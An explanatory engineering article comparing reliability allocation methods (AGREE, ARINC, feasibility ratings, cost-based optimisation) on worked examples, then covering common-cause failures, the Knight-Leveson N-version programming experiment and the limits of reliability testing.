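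Malaiya describes the same problem in software. The formula can give a negative testing time for a module tested thoroughly in earlier projects, so he leaves such modules out and applies the formula to the rest.

Malaiya's example has five blocks of software, from 1,000 to 20,000 lines long, with current failure rates between 0.046 and 0.092 per unit of time. Only one block runs at a time, so each block contributes to the system's failure rate in proportion to its running time. Both the constant c and the running time are proportional to length, so all five blocks end at the same rate, 0.04, which is also the system's goal. The largest block needs 3,620 units of testing time and the smallest about 30. Malaiya calculates that dividing roughly the same total testing time equally among the blocks would leave the system with a failure rate of 0.055, and that using it all on the largest block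 would leave it with 0.043.

Engineers can use this method to divide a reliability goal among software modules, which is harder with the other methods. The method assumes that failures decline smoothly as testing continues and that the tests resemble real use.

### Choosing from a price list

Often a team must choose among specific improvements, such as fitting a sealed connector or changing to a better supplier, each with a fixed price and a fixed effect on reliability. Dynamic programming, one of the two techniques missing from the 1998 handbook, finds the cheapest combination that meets the goal by adding one subsystem at a time.

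Let Fₖ(r) be the lowest cost at which the first k subsystems together reach a reliability of at least r. If subsystem k has options y, each with a cost Cₖ(y), then

Fₖ(r) = the minimum over y of Cₖ(y) + Fₖ₋₁(r/y)

For each option, the formula calculates the reliability the earlier subsystems must still achieve and finds the cheapest way to achieve it. The answer is Fₙ(R*). An engineer can also drop any partial plan if another is at least as reliable and costs no more. With ten options for each of six subsystems, there are a million complete plans, and this method avoids listing most of them.

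Reliability Analytics works through an example with three subsystems at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.97. Their product is 0.875 and the goal is 0.90. The calculation starts with subsystem 3 and adds the others in turn. Two of the plans show how it works:

- Leaving subsystems 2 and 3 alone costs nothing and gives the pair a reliability of 0.9215. Subsystem 1 must then reach 0.90/0.9215, or 0.977. The cheapest sufficient option raises it to 0.98 for $16,500.
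- Raising subsystem 2 to 0.98 costs $81,200 and gives the pair 0.9506. Subsystem 1 then needs only 0.947, which it already exceeds.

Both plans give the system a reliability of 0.9031, but the second costs almost five times as much. The first is the cheapest of all the combinations in the example. The minimum-effort algorithm would have raised subsystems 1 and 2 to 0.963 each, because it cannot account for their different prices.

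### How steeply costs rise

Cost functions other than the logarithmic one are possible. Jones compares several and concludes that most of them are close to a power curve, in which the total cost of a system is its original cost times (λ0/λ)^a, where a measures how hard reliability is to improve. He states these formulas for failure probabilities, which are almost proportional to failure rates when both are small.

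With a power curve, the cheapest shares are proportional to Kᵢ^(1/(1+a)), where Kᵢ is what subsystem i would cost at a failure rate of 1. The steeper the curve, the closer these shares are to equal apportionment. The last column of the table shows the shares for two subsystems with the same present failure rate, where one cost nine times as much to develop as the other and both still have to improve.

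| Basis of the cost curve in Jones | Total cost after halving the failure rate (original = 1) | Exponent a | Share of the dearer subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechtin's rule of thumb | 2 | logarithmic | 90% |
| Military equipment, 1988 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 85% |
| Rule of thumb for websites | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| About a dozen defence systems, 2011 | 9.4 | about 3.5 | 62% |
| Five defence systems, 2016 | 11.6 | about 4.2 | 60% |

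The more expensive subsystem always gets more than half, but the evidence on cost is too inconsistent to determine how much more. Halving the failure rate raises development cost by a fifth in one set of military data and multiplies it by more than ten in another. Jones concludes that the exponent ranges from 0.25 to about 2.5, although his own fits to the two recent data sets are higher.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the studies compare. The 2011 data cover items from pumps and gyroscopes to whole aircraft, and the small items had both the largest relative investments and the largest gains. An effort function describes how the cost of a single system changes as the system gradually improves, but Jones found no data that tracked this.

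A. Mettas proposed a curve in 2000 that allows for technical limits. The relative cost of a reliability R is

exp[(1 − f)(R − Rmin)/(Rmax − R)]

where Rmin is the component's present reliability and Rmax is the highest it can achieve. The feasibility, f, is a number between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the more rapidly the cost approaches infinity, as ReliaSoft's *Reliability Allocation and Optimization using BlockSim* explains. These are the relative costs for a component that is now at 0.90 and can never exceed 0.99:

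| Reliability | Cost when f = 0.9 | Cost when f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.98 | 2.2 | 55 |
| 0.985 | 5.5 | 4,900 |

The ceiling prevents the calculation from assigning a reliability that nobody can build, as it can with the logarithmic function. But the feasibility value is a judgement, like the ratings in the feasibility-of-objectives method, and it has a very large effect near the ceiling. The curve also starts at 1 for every component, so a cheap pump counts as much as an expensive engine unless the engineer multiplies the curve by a real cost, as Jones does.

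When the curve becomes very steep, a duplicate part may be cheaper than a better one. *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level* (Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu, 2026) derives conditions for choosing among such spares when the original parts' failures depend on one another.

### The Sandia study of 1960

Engineers were already working with unequal costs at the end of the 1950s. *Determination of Required Component Reliability from System Reliability Requirements* (Breipohl, 1960), a study for the weapons laboratory Sandia, cites two Stanford reports. In the first, from November 1958, A. Albert assumed the same cost function for every component. In the second, from October 1959, Albert and F. Proschan used the cost function K(−ln r)^(−a), where r is reliability and the constants K and a vary by device. Since −ln r equals λt, this is the power curve again. Yet the 1998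 military handbook includes only the version with the same cost function for every component.

Breipohl wanted to replace component requirements that he considered arbitrary and vague. He chose the cost curve

Y = K₁·e^(−K₂X) / X

where Y is the cost and X is the probability of a particular failure. Two estimates are enough to fix the constants. If a failure probability of 0.01 costs $10,000 and 0.008 costs $15,000, then K₂ is 91 and K₁ is 248.

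His worked example has three possible failures, A, B and C, any one of which makes the system fail. Their probabilities must add up to no more than 0.01.

| Failure | Cost of a probability of 0.01 | Cost of a probability of 0.005 | Cheapest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $100,000 | 0.0031 |
| B | $20,000 | $100,000 | 0.0024 |
| C | $10,000 | $200,000 | 0.0045 |

The requirements are set so that the next small reduction costs the same for all three failures, as in the Lagrange calculation above. C is the hardest to reduce, so it gets the largest allowance. The plan costs about $910,000, compared with $1.1 million if the total were split equally.

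All three requirements are below 0.005, the lowest probability for which the example has a cost estimate, so they depend on how the curve is extrapolated. A power curve through the same estimates gives almost the same division (0.0032, 0.0026 and 0.0042) but a total cost of about $1.3 million. The requirements in this example are therefore much more trustworthy than the budget.

Breipohl acknowledged that the data were sparse and that many curves would fit them. He defended his own curve only as reasonable and mathematically simple. His main argument was that without any cost relationship, an engineer chooses arbitrarily among many possible allocations. He also noted that some devices will hardly improve until basic research advances, whatever the development budget.

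He suggested that engineers who have only rough costs work in small steps. For each part, they estimate how much spending a given sum on it would reduce the probability of system failure. They improve the part with the largest reduction, then recalculate. They need only relative costs, such as a judgement that one part is twice as expensive to improve as another.

### When improvement comes in jumps

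Choosing improvements one at a time can miss the cheapest plan when each improvement is large. Suppose a system must have five fewer failures per thousand hours. A new connector removes four for $40,000, and a redesigned pump removes five for $60,000. The connector costs $10,000 per failure removed and the pump $12,000, so an engineer who takes the best value first buys the connector. The only way to remove the fifth failure is then to buy the pump as well, for a total of $100,000. The pump alone would have met the goal for $60,000. Dynamic programming finds the cheaper plan because it compares complete combinations of improvements.

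Fixed costs at the start of a programme have a similar effect. In the 1988 military data, raising the MTBF by 10 per cent adds 5 per cent to development cost, and doubling it adds 20 per cent. Per failure removed, the first 10 per cent increase in MTBF costs about 1.5 times as much as the rest of the doubling, which breaks the assumption that each reduction costs more than the last. It may then be cheaper to improve one subsystem a lot than to improve two a little, and the Lagrange formula can fail to give that allocation.

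### When spending on one part changes another

The optimisation adds up a separate cost for each subsystem. Suppose better cooling for $50,000 would cut the failures of both a radar and its computer by a fifth, while separate repairs with the same effect would cost $30,000 each. Cooling is cheaper for the system than $60,000 of repairs, but neither team would choose it from its own effort function. The same problem arises with a defect that makes both units fail together, since one repair helps both. Engineers can handle a few such measures by running the allocation with and without each one and comparing the totals.

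Improving one subsystem can also make another less reliable. If the radar team improves its unit by adding a heavy casing, the extra weight may shorten the life of the mounting. The plan would then be wrong, because it is based on the mounting's present failure rate.

### When the costs are guesses

With the logarithmic function, an error that multiplies every c by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged, just as multiplying every failure rate by the same factor does under ARINC. Errors that differ between subsystems make the plan more expensive. Suppose two subsystems have the same c and the same failure rate, and the system's failure rate must fall by half. The cheapest plan halves both rates. If someone overstates c for the first subsystem by 30 per cent, the plan costs only 1 per cent more than necessary. If they overstate it threefold, the plan cuts the first subsystem's failure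 rate by only 25 per cent and the second's by 75 per cent, and it costs 21 per cent more than necessary.

Rough cost estimates are therefore good enough, unless they are off by a factor of several. Errors that large are more likely for a new technology or an AI hazard than for a gearbox. An engineer may also be unsure how reliable each subsystem is now, which determines which ones need no work. Dale and Winterbottom (1986) give an algorithm for allocating development effort when component reliabilities are uncertain at various stages of development.

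## One system divided by all five methods

Applying all five methods to one system shows how much their results differ. The system comes from the ARINC example in *MIL-HDBK-338B*. It has three subsystems in series, which now fail 3, 1 and 4 times per thousand hours. The system must have a 0.90 probability of completing a 20-hour mission, which allows 5.268 system failures per thousand hours, compared with 8 now.

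The handbook gives no other information about these subsystems, so every row below the first is invented.

| Input | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present failures per thousand hours | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Modules | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Importance factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratings for intricacy, state of the art, performance time and environment | 5, 4, 10, 5 | 3, 2, 10, 5 | 7, 8, 10, 5 |
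| Relative cost of halving the failure rate | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The importance factors are all 1 because lower ones would make the AGREE rates add up to more than 5.268. The costs follow the logarithmic effort function.

### Six divisions of the same goal

The next table gives the allotted failures per thousand hours, with the change from the current rate in brackets. Cost-weighted allocation has two rows, one for the minimum-effort algorithm and one for the unequal costs above.

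| Method | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apportionment | 1.756 (−41%) | 1.756 (+76%) | 1.756 (−56%) |
| AGREE | 1.580 (−47%) | 1.054 (+5%) | 2.634 (−34%) |
| ARINC | 1.976 (−34%) | 0.659 (−34%) | 2.634 (−34%) |
| Feasibility of objectives | 1.285 (−57%) | 0.385 (−61%) | 3.598 (−10%) |
| Minimum effort | 2.134 (−29%) | 1.000 (0%) | 2.134 (−47%) |
| Unequal costs | 0.878 (−71%) | 0.878 (−12%) | 3.512 (−12%) |

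Every row adds up to 5.268, apart from rounding, so the system reaches 0.90 under all five methods. But the largest allowance for subsystem 2 is 4.6 times the smallest.

Under equal apportionment, the team for subsystem 2 is unlikely to make it worse on purpose, although it might accept a cheaper part. If subsystem 2 stays at 1.000 and the other two meet their goals, the total is 4.512 and the system's reliability is 0.914. Dividing the unused 0.756 equally between the other two raises each allowance to 2.134, the same as the minimum-effort result.

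AGREE also allows subsystem 2 to fail slightly more often than it does now. Subsystem 2 has a fifth of the modules but causes only an eighth of the failures, so its modules must be more reliable than average, which a module count doesn't reflect. AGREE and ARINC give subsystem 3 the same allowance only because it happens to have half the modules and cause half the failures.

The feasibility method gives the most uneven division because it multiplies the ratings. All three subsystems have the same ratings for performance time and environment, so only intricacy and state of the art affect the shares. Subsystem 2 would receive 20 per cent of the allowance based on intricacy alone and 14 per cent based on state of the art alone, but multiplying the two ratings gives it 7 per cent. The most reliable subsystem must therefore make the largest percentage cut, while the least reliable one has to improve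 by only a tenth.

When costs are unequal, most of the reduction in failures comes from subsystem 1, because it is cheap to improve and still has many failures to remove. Subsystem 2 is just as cheap to improve, but its failure rate is already close to the point where further cuts stop being worth the money.

Five of the six rows come from one formula, in which each subsystem's share is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. The weights are 1, 1 and 1 for equal apportionment; 30, 20 and 50 for AGREE; 3, 1 and 4 for ARINC; 1,000, 300 and 2,800 for the feasibility method; and 1, 1 and 4 for the unequal costs. The minimum-effort algorithm is the exception because it holds subsystem 2 at its present rate. PTC's *Allocation Methods* describes a "base" option in the company's software that lets users enter their own weights, so an engineer could use it to reproduce any of the other five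 rows.

The NASA report *Applicability and Limitations of Reliability Allocation Methods* (Cruz, 2016) uses the usual classification, which separates weighting-factor methods from optimal allocation. The two groups overlap in the example, because under logarithmic costs the optimum is also a set of weights. An engineer who picks a method is mostly deciding what justifies a larger allowance.

### What the wrong division costs

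We can compare the six divisions by cost. Suppose the constant in the effort function is either $100,000 for every subsystem, or $100,000 for subsystems 1 and 2 and $400,000 for subsystem 3. A subsystem adds no cost if its allowance exceeds its present rate.

| Method | Total if all three cost the same to improve | Total if subsystem 3 costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Equal apportionment | $136,000 | $383,000 |
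| AGREE | $106,000 | $231,000 |
| ARINC | $125,000 | $251,000 |
| Feasibility of objectives | $191,000 | $223,000 |
| Minimum effort | $97,000 | $285,000 |
| Unequal costs | $149,000 | $188,000 |

In both columns, the most expensive division costs about twice as much as the cheapest. The minimum-effort algorithm gives the cheapest division when costs are equal, as it assumes, and the second most expensive when subsystem 3 costs more than the others. The feasibility method goes from most expensive to second cheapest because the invented ratings happen to rank subsystem 3 as the hardest to build. The method would lose this advantage if the ratings tracked cost less closely.

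The ARINC and AGREE totals are at most about a third above the cheapest total in both columns. For this system, either method would be a reasonable choice for an engineer who suspects costs differ but cannot tell which subsystem is the expensive one. That result depends on the invented inputs and the logarithmic function, so an engineer would need to repeat the calculation with their own figures before relying on it.

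### What each method requires

In *MIL-HDBK-338B*, the choice of method depends on "the amount of subsystem definition available" and on how much rigour the engineers want. For Varuvel and Pruno, it depends on the available data and the factors the engineers have to consider. NASA's standard for reliability and maintainability generally lets programmes select their own processes. No handbook or manual cited here assigns each of the five methods to a named design stage.

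The last column of this table therefore gives what must be known before each method can be used, and includes a stage only where a source gives one.

| Method | What engineers must know | Assumption about independence | Assumption about failure rates | Assumption about cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apportionment | Number of subsystems | Product rule only | None | Leaves cost out | When nothing else is known, as a first draft |
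| AGREE | Module counts, importance factors, operating times | Importance factors stay right when failures share a cause | All modules fail equally often | Leaves cost out | Once the design is definite enough to count modules |
| ARINC | Present failure rate of each subsystem | Each system failure appears in only one subsystem's record | Rates are right, or all wrong by the same factor | Leaves cost out | Once every subsystem has a past or estimated rate |
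| Feasibility of objectives | Four ratings for each subsystem | Each rating measures a separate difficulty | Products of ratings are proportional to achievable rates | Difficulty stands in for cost | When there is no detailed failure history |
| Minimum effort | Present reliability of each subsystem | Work on one subsystem leaves the others unchanged | Rates are known or estimated | The same effort function for all | During development, once reliabilities are measured or estimated |
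| Unequal costs | Present rate and effort function of each subsystem | Work on one subsystem leaves the others unchanged | Rates are known or estimated | Relative costs are roughly right | Early, to plan improvement, and late, to correct a shortfall |

The handbook's general assumptions for a block diagram include independence and all equipment inputs staying within their specified limits. A power supply that drifts out of range can violate both.

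The entry for AGREE follows from its inputs. ReliaSoft states that users do not need a detailed failure history for the feasibility method. The entry for unequal costs has the best support. SaRS's *R&M Allocation and Apportionment*, a chapter of the British defence manual, describes a "growth apportionment" that divides the necessary improvement among subsystems at the least cost. Engineers use it early in a programme to work out how much improvement the whole system needs, and later to plan the recovery of a system that has fallen short. Anderson (1976), in *Reliability Design Handbook*, also places an "optimum cost allocation approach" in the concept and validation phase. Both sources therefore support considering cost before all the failure data are in.

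### Moving from one method to the next

Allocation can begin with very little information about the design. *MIL-HDBK-338-1A* describes five levels of block diagram, from the whole system down to individual parts, and states that the top two are adequate for allocation. Engineers can usually draw those two from information they have in the planning phase. For a new system, they may start with equal apportionment, which gives every subsystem the same goal. Accendo Reliability, a website for practising engineers, accepts equal goals as a way to start discussion among design teams but strongly advises against keeping them.

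What comes next depends on which data arrive first. Ratings take a meeting, while module counts take a preliminary design. Failure rates can come before either if the subsystems resemble existing equipment. For the system above, a team that started with equal shares and then used ratings, module counts, failure rates and costs in turn would give subsystem 2 these goals:

| Basis of the allocation | Required MTBF of subsystem 2 (hours) |
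|---|---|
| Number of subsystems | 569 |
| Ratings | 2,594 |
| Module counts | 949 |
| Failure rates | 1,519 |
| Failure rates and costs | 1,139 |

If a supplier signed a contract for 569 hours, the requirement would more than quadruple after the ratings meeting and then fall by almost two thirds, even though the subsystem has averaged 1,000 hours throughout. Early goals are therefore safer as working figures than as contract terms. A project that already has failure rates for every subsystem has little reason to do the ratings.

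A project that adopts ARINC can keep the method and recalculate the shares each time it improves its predicted failure rates. *MIL-HDBK-338B* gives a typical sequence for these predictions. Engineers compare the design with similar equipment in the conceptual phase, count parts in preliminary design, analyse the stress on each part in final design, and add test or field data in the test phase.

The *Reliability Engineer's Toolkit* (Rome Laboratory, 1993), published by the successor to the Rome Air Development Center, recommends that contractors deliver their reliability prediction 30 days before the preliminary design review and again 30 days before the critical design review. It also summarises the defence policy of the time, which treated allocation, prediction and design analysis as one iterative process.

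A failure rate based only on the type of equipment may be very imprecise. The toolkit lists typical MTBFs of 500 to 10,000 hours for airborne radios. If subsystem 2 were such a radio and engineers knew nothing else about it, its present rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2 failures per thousand hours. ARINC would then allow it between 0.07 and 1.17 failures per thousand hours, a sixteenfold range. In the six divisions of the original system, the rates allowed for subsystem 2 differed by a factor of only 4.6. With data this vague, a better estimate of the subsystem's present rate would improve the allocation more than a better method would.

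### Using several methods at once

Engineers rarely get data for all the subsystems at once, but they can start allocating with what they have. Suppose only subsystem 2 has a field record, and its team will keep the present design. The engineers can set its rate at 1.000 and divide the remaining 4.268 between the other two by their ratings, which gives 1.123 to subsystem 1 and 3.145 to subsystem 3. This avoids the least sensible result of the feasibility method, the 61 per cent cut for the most reliable subsystem.

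An allocation can also use different methods at different levels of the system. ARINC gives subsystem 3 an allowance of 2.634. If subsystem 3 consists of two new units with 20 and 30 modules, there may be no failure rate for either, but AGREE can divide the 2.634 into 1.054 and 1.580. *MIL-HDBK-338-1A* lists a computer program of this mixed kind, APRDCT, which combined failure rates, weights for each component's operating conditions, and separate goals for each stage of the contract.

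Running several methods on the same system also shows, with little effort, which goals need more study. Every division above requires subsystem 1 to improve by at least 29 per cent and subsystem 3 by at least 10 per cent, so both teams can start work before anyone settles on a method. Only some of them require any improvement in subsystem 2. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when their inputs carry nearly the same information, as AGREE's module counts and the intricacy ratings do.

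Later revisions are easier if the first allocation leaves something in reserve. SaRS advises specifying somewhat more than the allotted reliability for each item, to leave spare capacity for shortfalls. If the engineers hold back a tenth of the 5.268 and divide the rest using the ARINC method, the three subsystems get 1.778, 0.593 and 2.371. The reserve of 0.527 is almost as large as subsystem 2's allowance. However, every team must then make a deeper cut at the start, 41 per cent instead of 34, and some of that work will prove unnecessary if the later data are good.

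## Checking an allocation: dependence, testing and redesign

In the three-subsystem example, every allocation adds up to 5.268 failures per thousand hours, but this doesn't guarantee that a real system will stay within that total. Engineers therefore check how the subsystems' failures depend on one another, test the equipment against its goals, and redesign whatever falls short.

### Dependence in a series system

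Two parts in series, A and B, make the system fail with probability

P(A or B fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail)

The last term is never negative, which is why a series system's failure probability cannot exceed the sum of its parts' probabilities.

Suppose three parts each fail on 3.45 per cent of missions.

| Relation between the failures | Probability that the system fails |
|---|---|
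| No two parts ever fail on the same mission | 10.35% |
| The failures are independent | 10.0% |
| All three parts always fail together | 3.45% |

The product rule gives the middle row. If parts tend to fail on the same missions (positive dependence), the true figure moves towards the bottom row, so the product rule underestimates the system's reliability. It can overestimate it by at most 0.35 of a percentage point. An engineer who ignores dependence in a series system may therefore demand too much reliability from the parts, but will hardly ever demand too little. If the three parts always failed together, each could fail on 10 per cent of missions and the system would still reach 0.90.

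This guarantee holds only if each part's failure probability is the one it has inside the system. A rate measured in isolation can be too low because it misses cascades, in which trouble in one part causes another to fail. Suppose a transmitter is allowed 1.2 failures per thousand hours and has 1.0 on the test bench. In the equipment cabinet it relies on a cooling fan, which the block diagram omits because the system can run for a while without it. The fan stops twice per thousand hours, and 30% of those stops overheat the transmitter until it fails. The transmitter's rate in the system is therefore 1.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 failures per thousand hours, which is above its limit even though it passed its test.

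If the designers had counted the fan as essential, every fan stoppage would already be a system failure, and the burnt-out transmitter would not add another. A cascade invalidates a series budget only when it starts in something the budget leaves out, such as an unlisted part, a neighbouring machine or a voltage drift that isn't counted as a failure. Measuring the transmitter's failure rate in the cabinet solves the problem.

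### Dependence between redundant parts

With redundancy the error is in the opposite direction, because parts that tend to fail together make the system less reliable than the product rule predicts. When two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, both fail at once 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 100 if they always fail together.

ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical common causes of failure. The nuclear industry led the work on such failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling them to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

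The simplest model uses one extra number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause disabling all the redundant parts at once. If each of n identical parts fails with probability p, a shared cause strikes with probability βp, and each part fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p. The probability that all n fail is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

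For two safeguards with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared causes contribute 0.001 and the separate failures only 0.000081. The total is 0.00108, or about 1 in 925.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |

At a beta factor of 10 per cent, a third safeguard barely helps, because the term βp does not depend on the number of safeguards. Halving each safeguard's failure probability would reduce the pair's failure probability to 1 in 1,900, and halving β would reduce it to 1 in 1,700. The lecture slides *Common Cause Failure* give a more extreme case of ten components, each failing with probability 0.01. If they are independent, all ten fail with probability 10⁻²⁰. If one failure in a hundred has a common cause, that probability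 rises to about 10⁻⁴.

These figures affect how engineers divide a redundant block's goal among its parts. If a pair of safeguards may fail together only 1 time in 10,000, then under the product rule each safeguard may fail 1 time in 100. With a beta factor of 10 per cent, each may fail only about 1 time in 1,000, so goals that assume independence would be ten times too loose.

The model assumes that every shared cause disables all the parts, which is too pessimistic where a fault might disable only two out of four. Rausand and Lundteigen also cover models with more parameters, but estimating each parameter requires data on several parts failing together, which is rare in good equipment.

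Cascades also weaken redundancy. Suppose two pumps share a load, and each would fail with probability 0.01 during a mission at its normal half of the load. When one fails, the other has to carry everything, and its failure rate rises fivefold. If λ is each pump's normal rate, the first failure comes at rate 2λ and the second follows at rate 5λ. Over a mission of length t, this gives

∫₀ᵗ 2λ · 5λ(t − s) ds = 5(λt)²

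The pair therefore fails about 1 time in 2,000 instead of 1 time in 10,000, even with no outside cause acting on both pumps.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so duplicating software does not protect against them. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The calculated benefit depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

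Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

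The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the 28th program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The worst program failed 9,656 times. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

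For each input, the probability that at least two programs fail is 1 minus the probability that none or only one fails. If the programs failed independently at their observed rates, there would be about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, a tenth of what the researchers saw. The difference is 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

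The published counts also show how much voting would have helped. An average program failed on 702 inputs in a million. Across all 2,925 ways of choosing three of the 27 programs, at least two of the three failed on the same input an average of 37 times in a million. If any such coincidence defeats the vote, voting among three programs reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600. Using diverse programs was still worthwhile, but an allocation that assumed independence would have overstated the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

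Contact between the students does not explain the result, because the common faults that the researchers first analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all faults appeared in two or more programs.

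Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that programs may fail on the same inputs even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, a randomly chosen program fails on 7 per cent of the hard inputs, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.0007 of all inputs, about the average in the experiment. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.07², or 0.000049, of all inputs, which is 100 times the 0.00000049 expected if their failures were independent.

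The experiment has limits. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson confined their conclusion to this one problem. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what the study did. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

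N-version programming was rare for a long time because extra versions were expensive. Language models have made them cheap, and people have started to experiment with generating many versions, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). However, programs generated by the same model may well contain the same mistakes.

### Checking a goal by test

A reliability prediction can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so it cannot prove that a subsystem meets its goal. *MIL-HDBK-338B* uses representative test results to decide whether the goal is met, and advises the customer to state in the specification how, when and where the test will be run, and who will run it.

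The simplest result is a test without failures. A part with failure rate λ survives T hours with probability e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability is down to 5 per cent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3/T

Doctors use the same rule, counting patients instead of hours. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) puts the upper limit on a complication's probability at 3/n after n operations without one, if n is more than 30.

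These are the failure-free hours needed to show, at the 95 per cent level, that the example system meets its ARINC goals:

| | Allowed failures per thousand hours | Failure-free test hours |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystem 1 | 1.976 | 1,516 |
| Subsystem 2 | 0.659 | 4,549 |
| Subsystem 3 | 2.634 | 1,137 |
| Whole system | 5.268 | 569 |

Testing the subsystems one by one takes about 7,200 hours, while testing the assembled system takes 569. The system test also catches cascading failures like the one involving the fan and the transmitter, but it comes late, when changes are expensive.

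A system that exactly meets its goal has only a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test by running for 569 hours without a failure. A system with a quarter of the allowed failure rate still passes less than half the time. A longer test that tolerates one failure improves the better system's odds. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.74/T, so a 900-hour test with at most one failure supports the same claim, and the better system passes it 67 per cent of the time.

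### Goals too strict to test

For the aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated the testing time for a goal ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure of a system that just meets this goal would come after 114 years on average. One failure is too little evidence to tell a good system from a bad one, and waiting for three would take 342 years.

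Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of running for another t₀ is therefore one half, whatever t₀ is. For even odds of running a billion more hours, the system must already have run for a billion. An observer with strong prior evidence needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence. If engineers want even odds of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, they must essentially believe in those odds before testing begins.

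Redundancy does not get round this limit, as Butler and Finelli show. Engineers could test three programs of modest reliability and multiply their failure probabilities, but this is valid only if the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails on one input in a million and the system handles one input per second. If the failures are independent, a majority vote fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Otherwise, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour, and only measuring joint failures directly can narrow it down. If instead each program fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and joint failures occur 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the programs are independent and claim a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is hundreds of times too low.

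Faster computers have since let engineers simulate very extensive testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but they argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment correctly recognises a failure. They still consider their basic message valid. Some requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 10⁷ demands, and the one for a proposed later reactor no more than once in 10⁹.

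A system may meet a reliability goal even if testing cannot confirm it. In a discussion of airliner software, Bishop supposes that tests can show no better than 10⁻⁴ catastrophic failures per hour for each critical system. With 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year. Airliners actually had about 40 accidents a year from all causes. Avionics are therefore far more reliable than tests alone could show, but as Bishop notes, this becomes known only after the aircraft are in service. Such late evidence is much less useful for a hazard whose first failure would be a catastrophe.

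### When a subsystem misses its goal

When a subsystem cannot reach its goal even after engineers have divided the system goal again, *MIL-HDBK-338B* offers four remedies:

1. Find more reliable parts.
2. Simplify the design by using fewer parts, if performance does not suffer.
3. Derate the parts, which means running them below their rated stress.
4. Add redundancy where the other three do not apply.

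Suppose that after development the three subsystems in the example fail 1.7, 0.6 and 3.4 times per thousand hours. The total is 5.7, so the system's reliability over 20 hours is 0.892, below the goal. Subsystems 1 and 2 are below their ARINC allowances of 1.976 and 0.659. Transferring their surplus to subsystem 3 raises its allowance from 2.634 to 2.968, so its team has to remove 0.43 failures per thousand hours instead of 0.77.

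Better relays might remove 0.25 of these, omitting an unnecessary display circuit might remove 0.08, and running the power transistors at a lower voltage might remove 0.12. These changes would reduce subsystem 3 to 2.95 and the total to 5.25, so the system's reliability would just reach 0.90.

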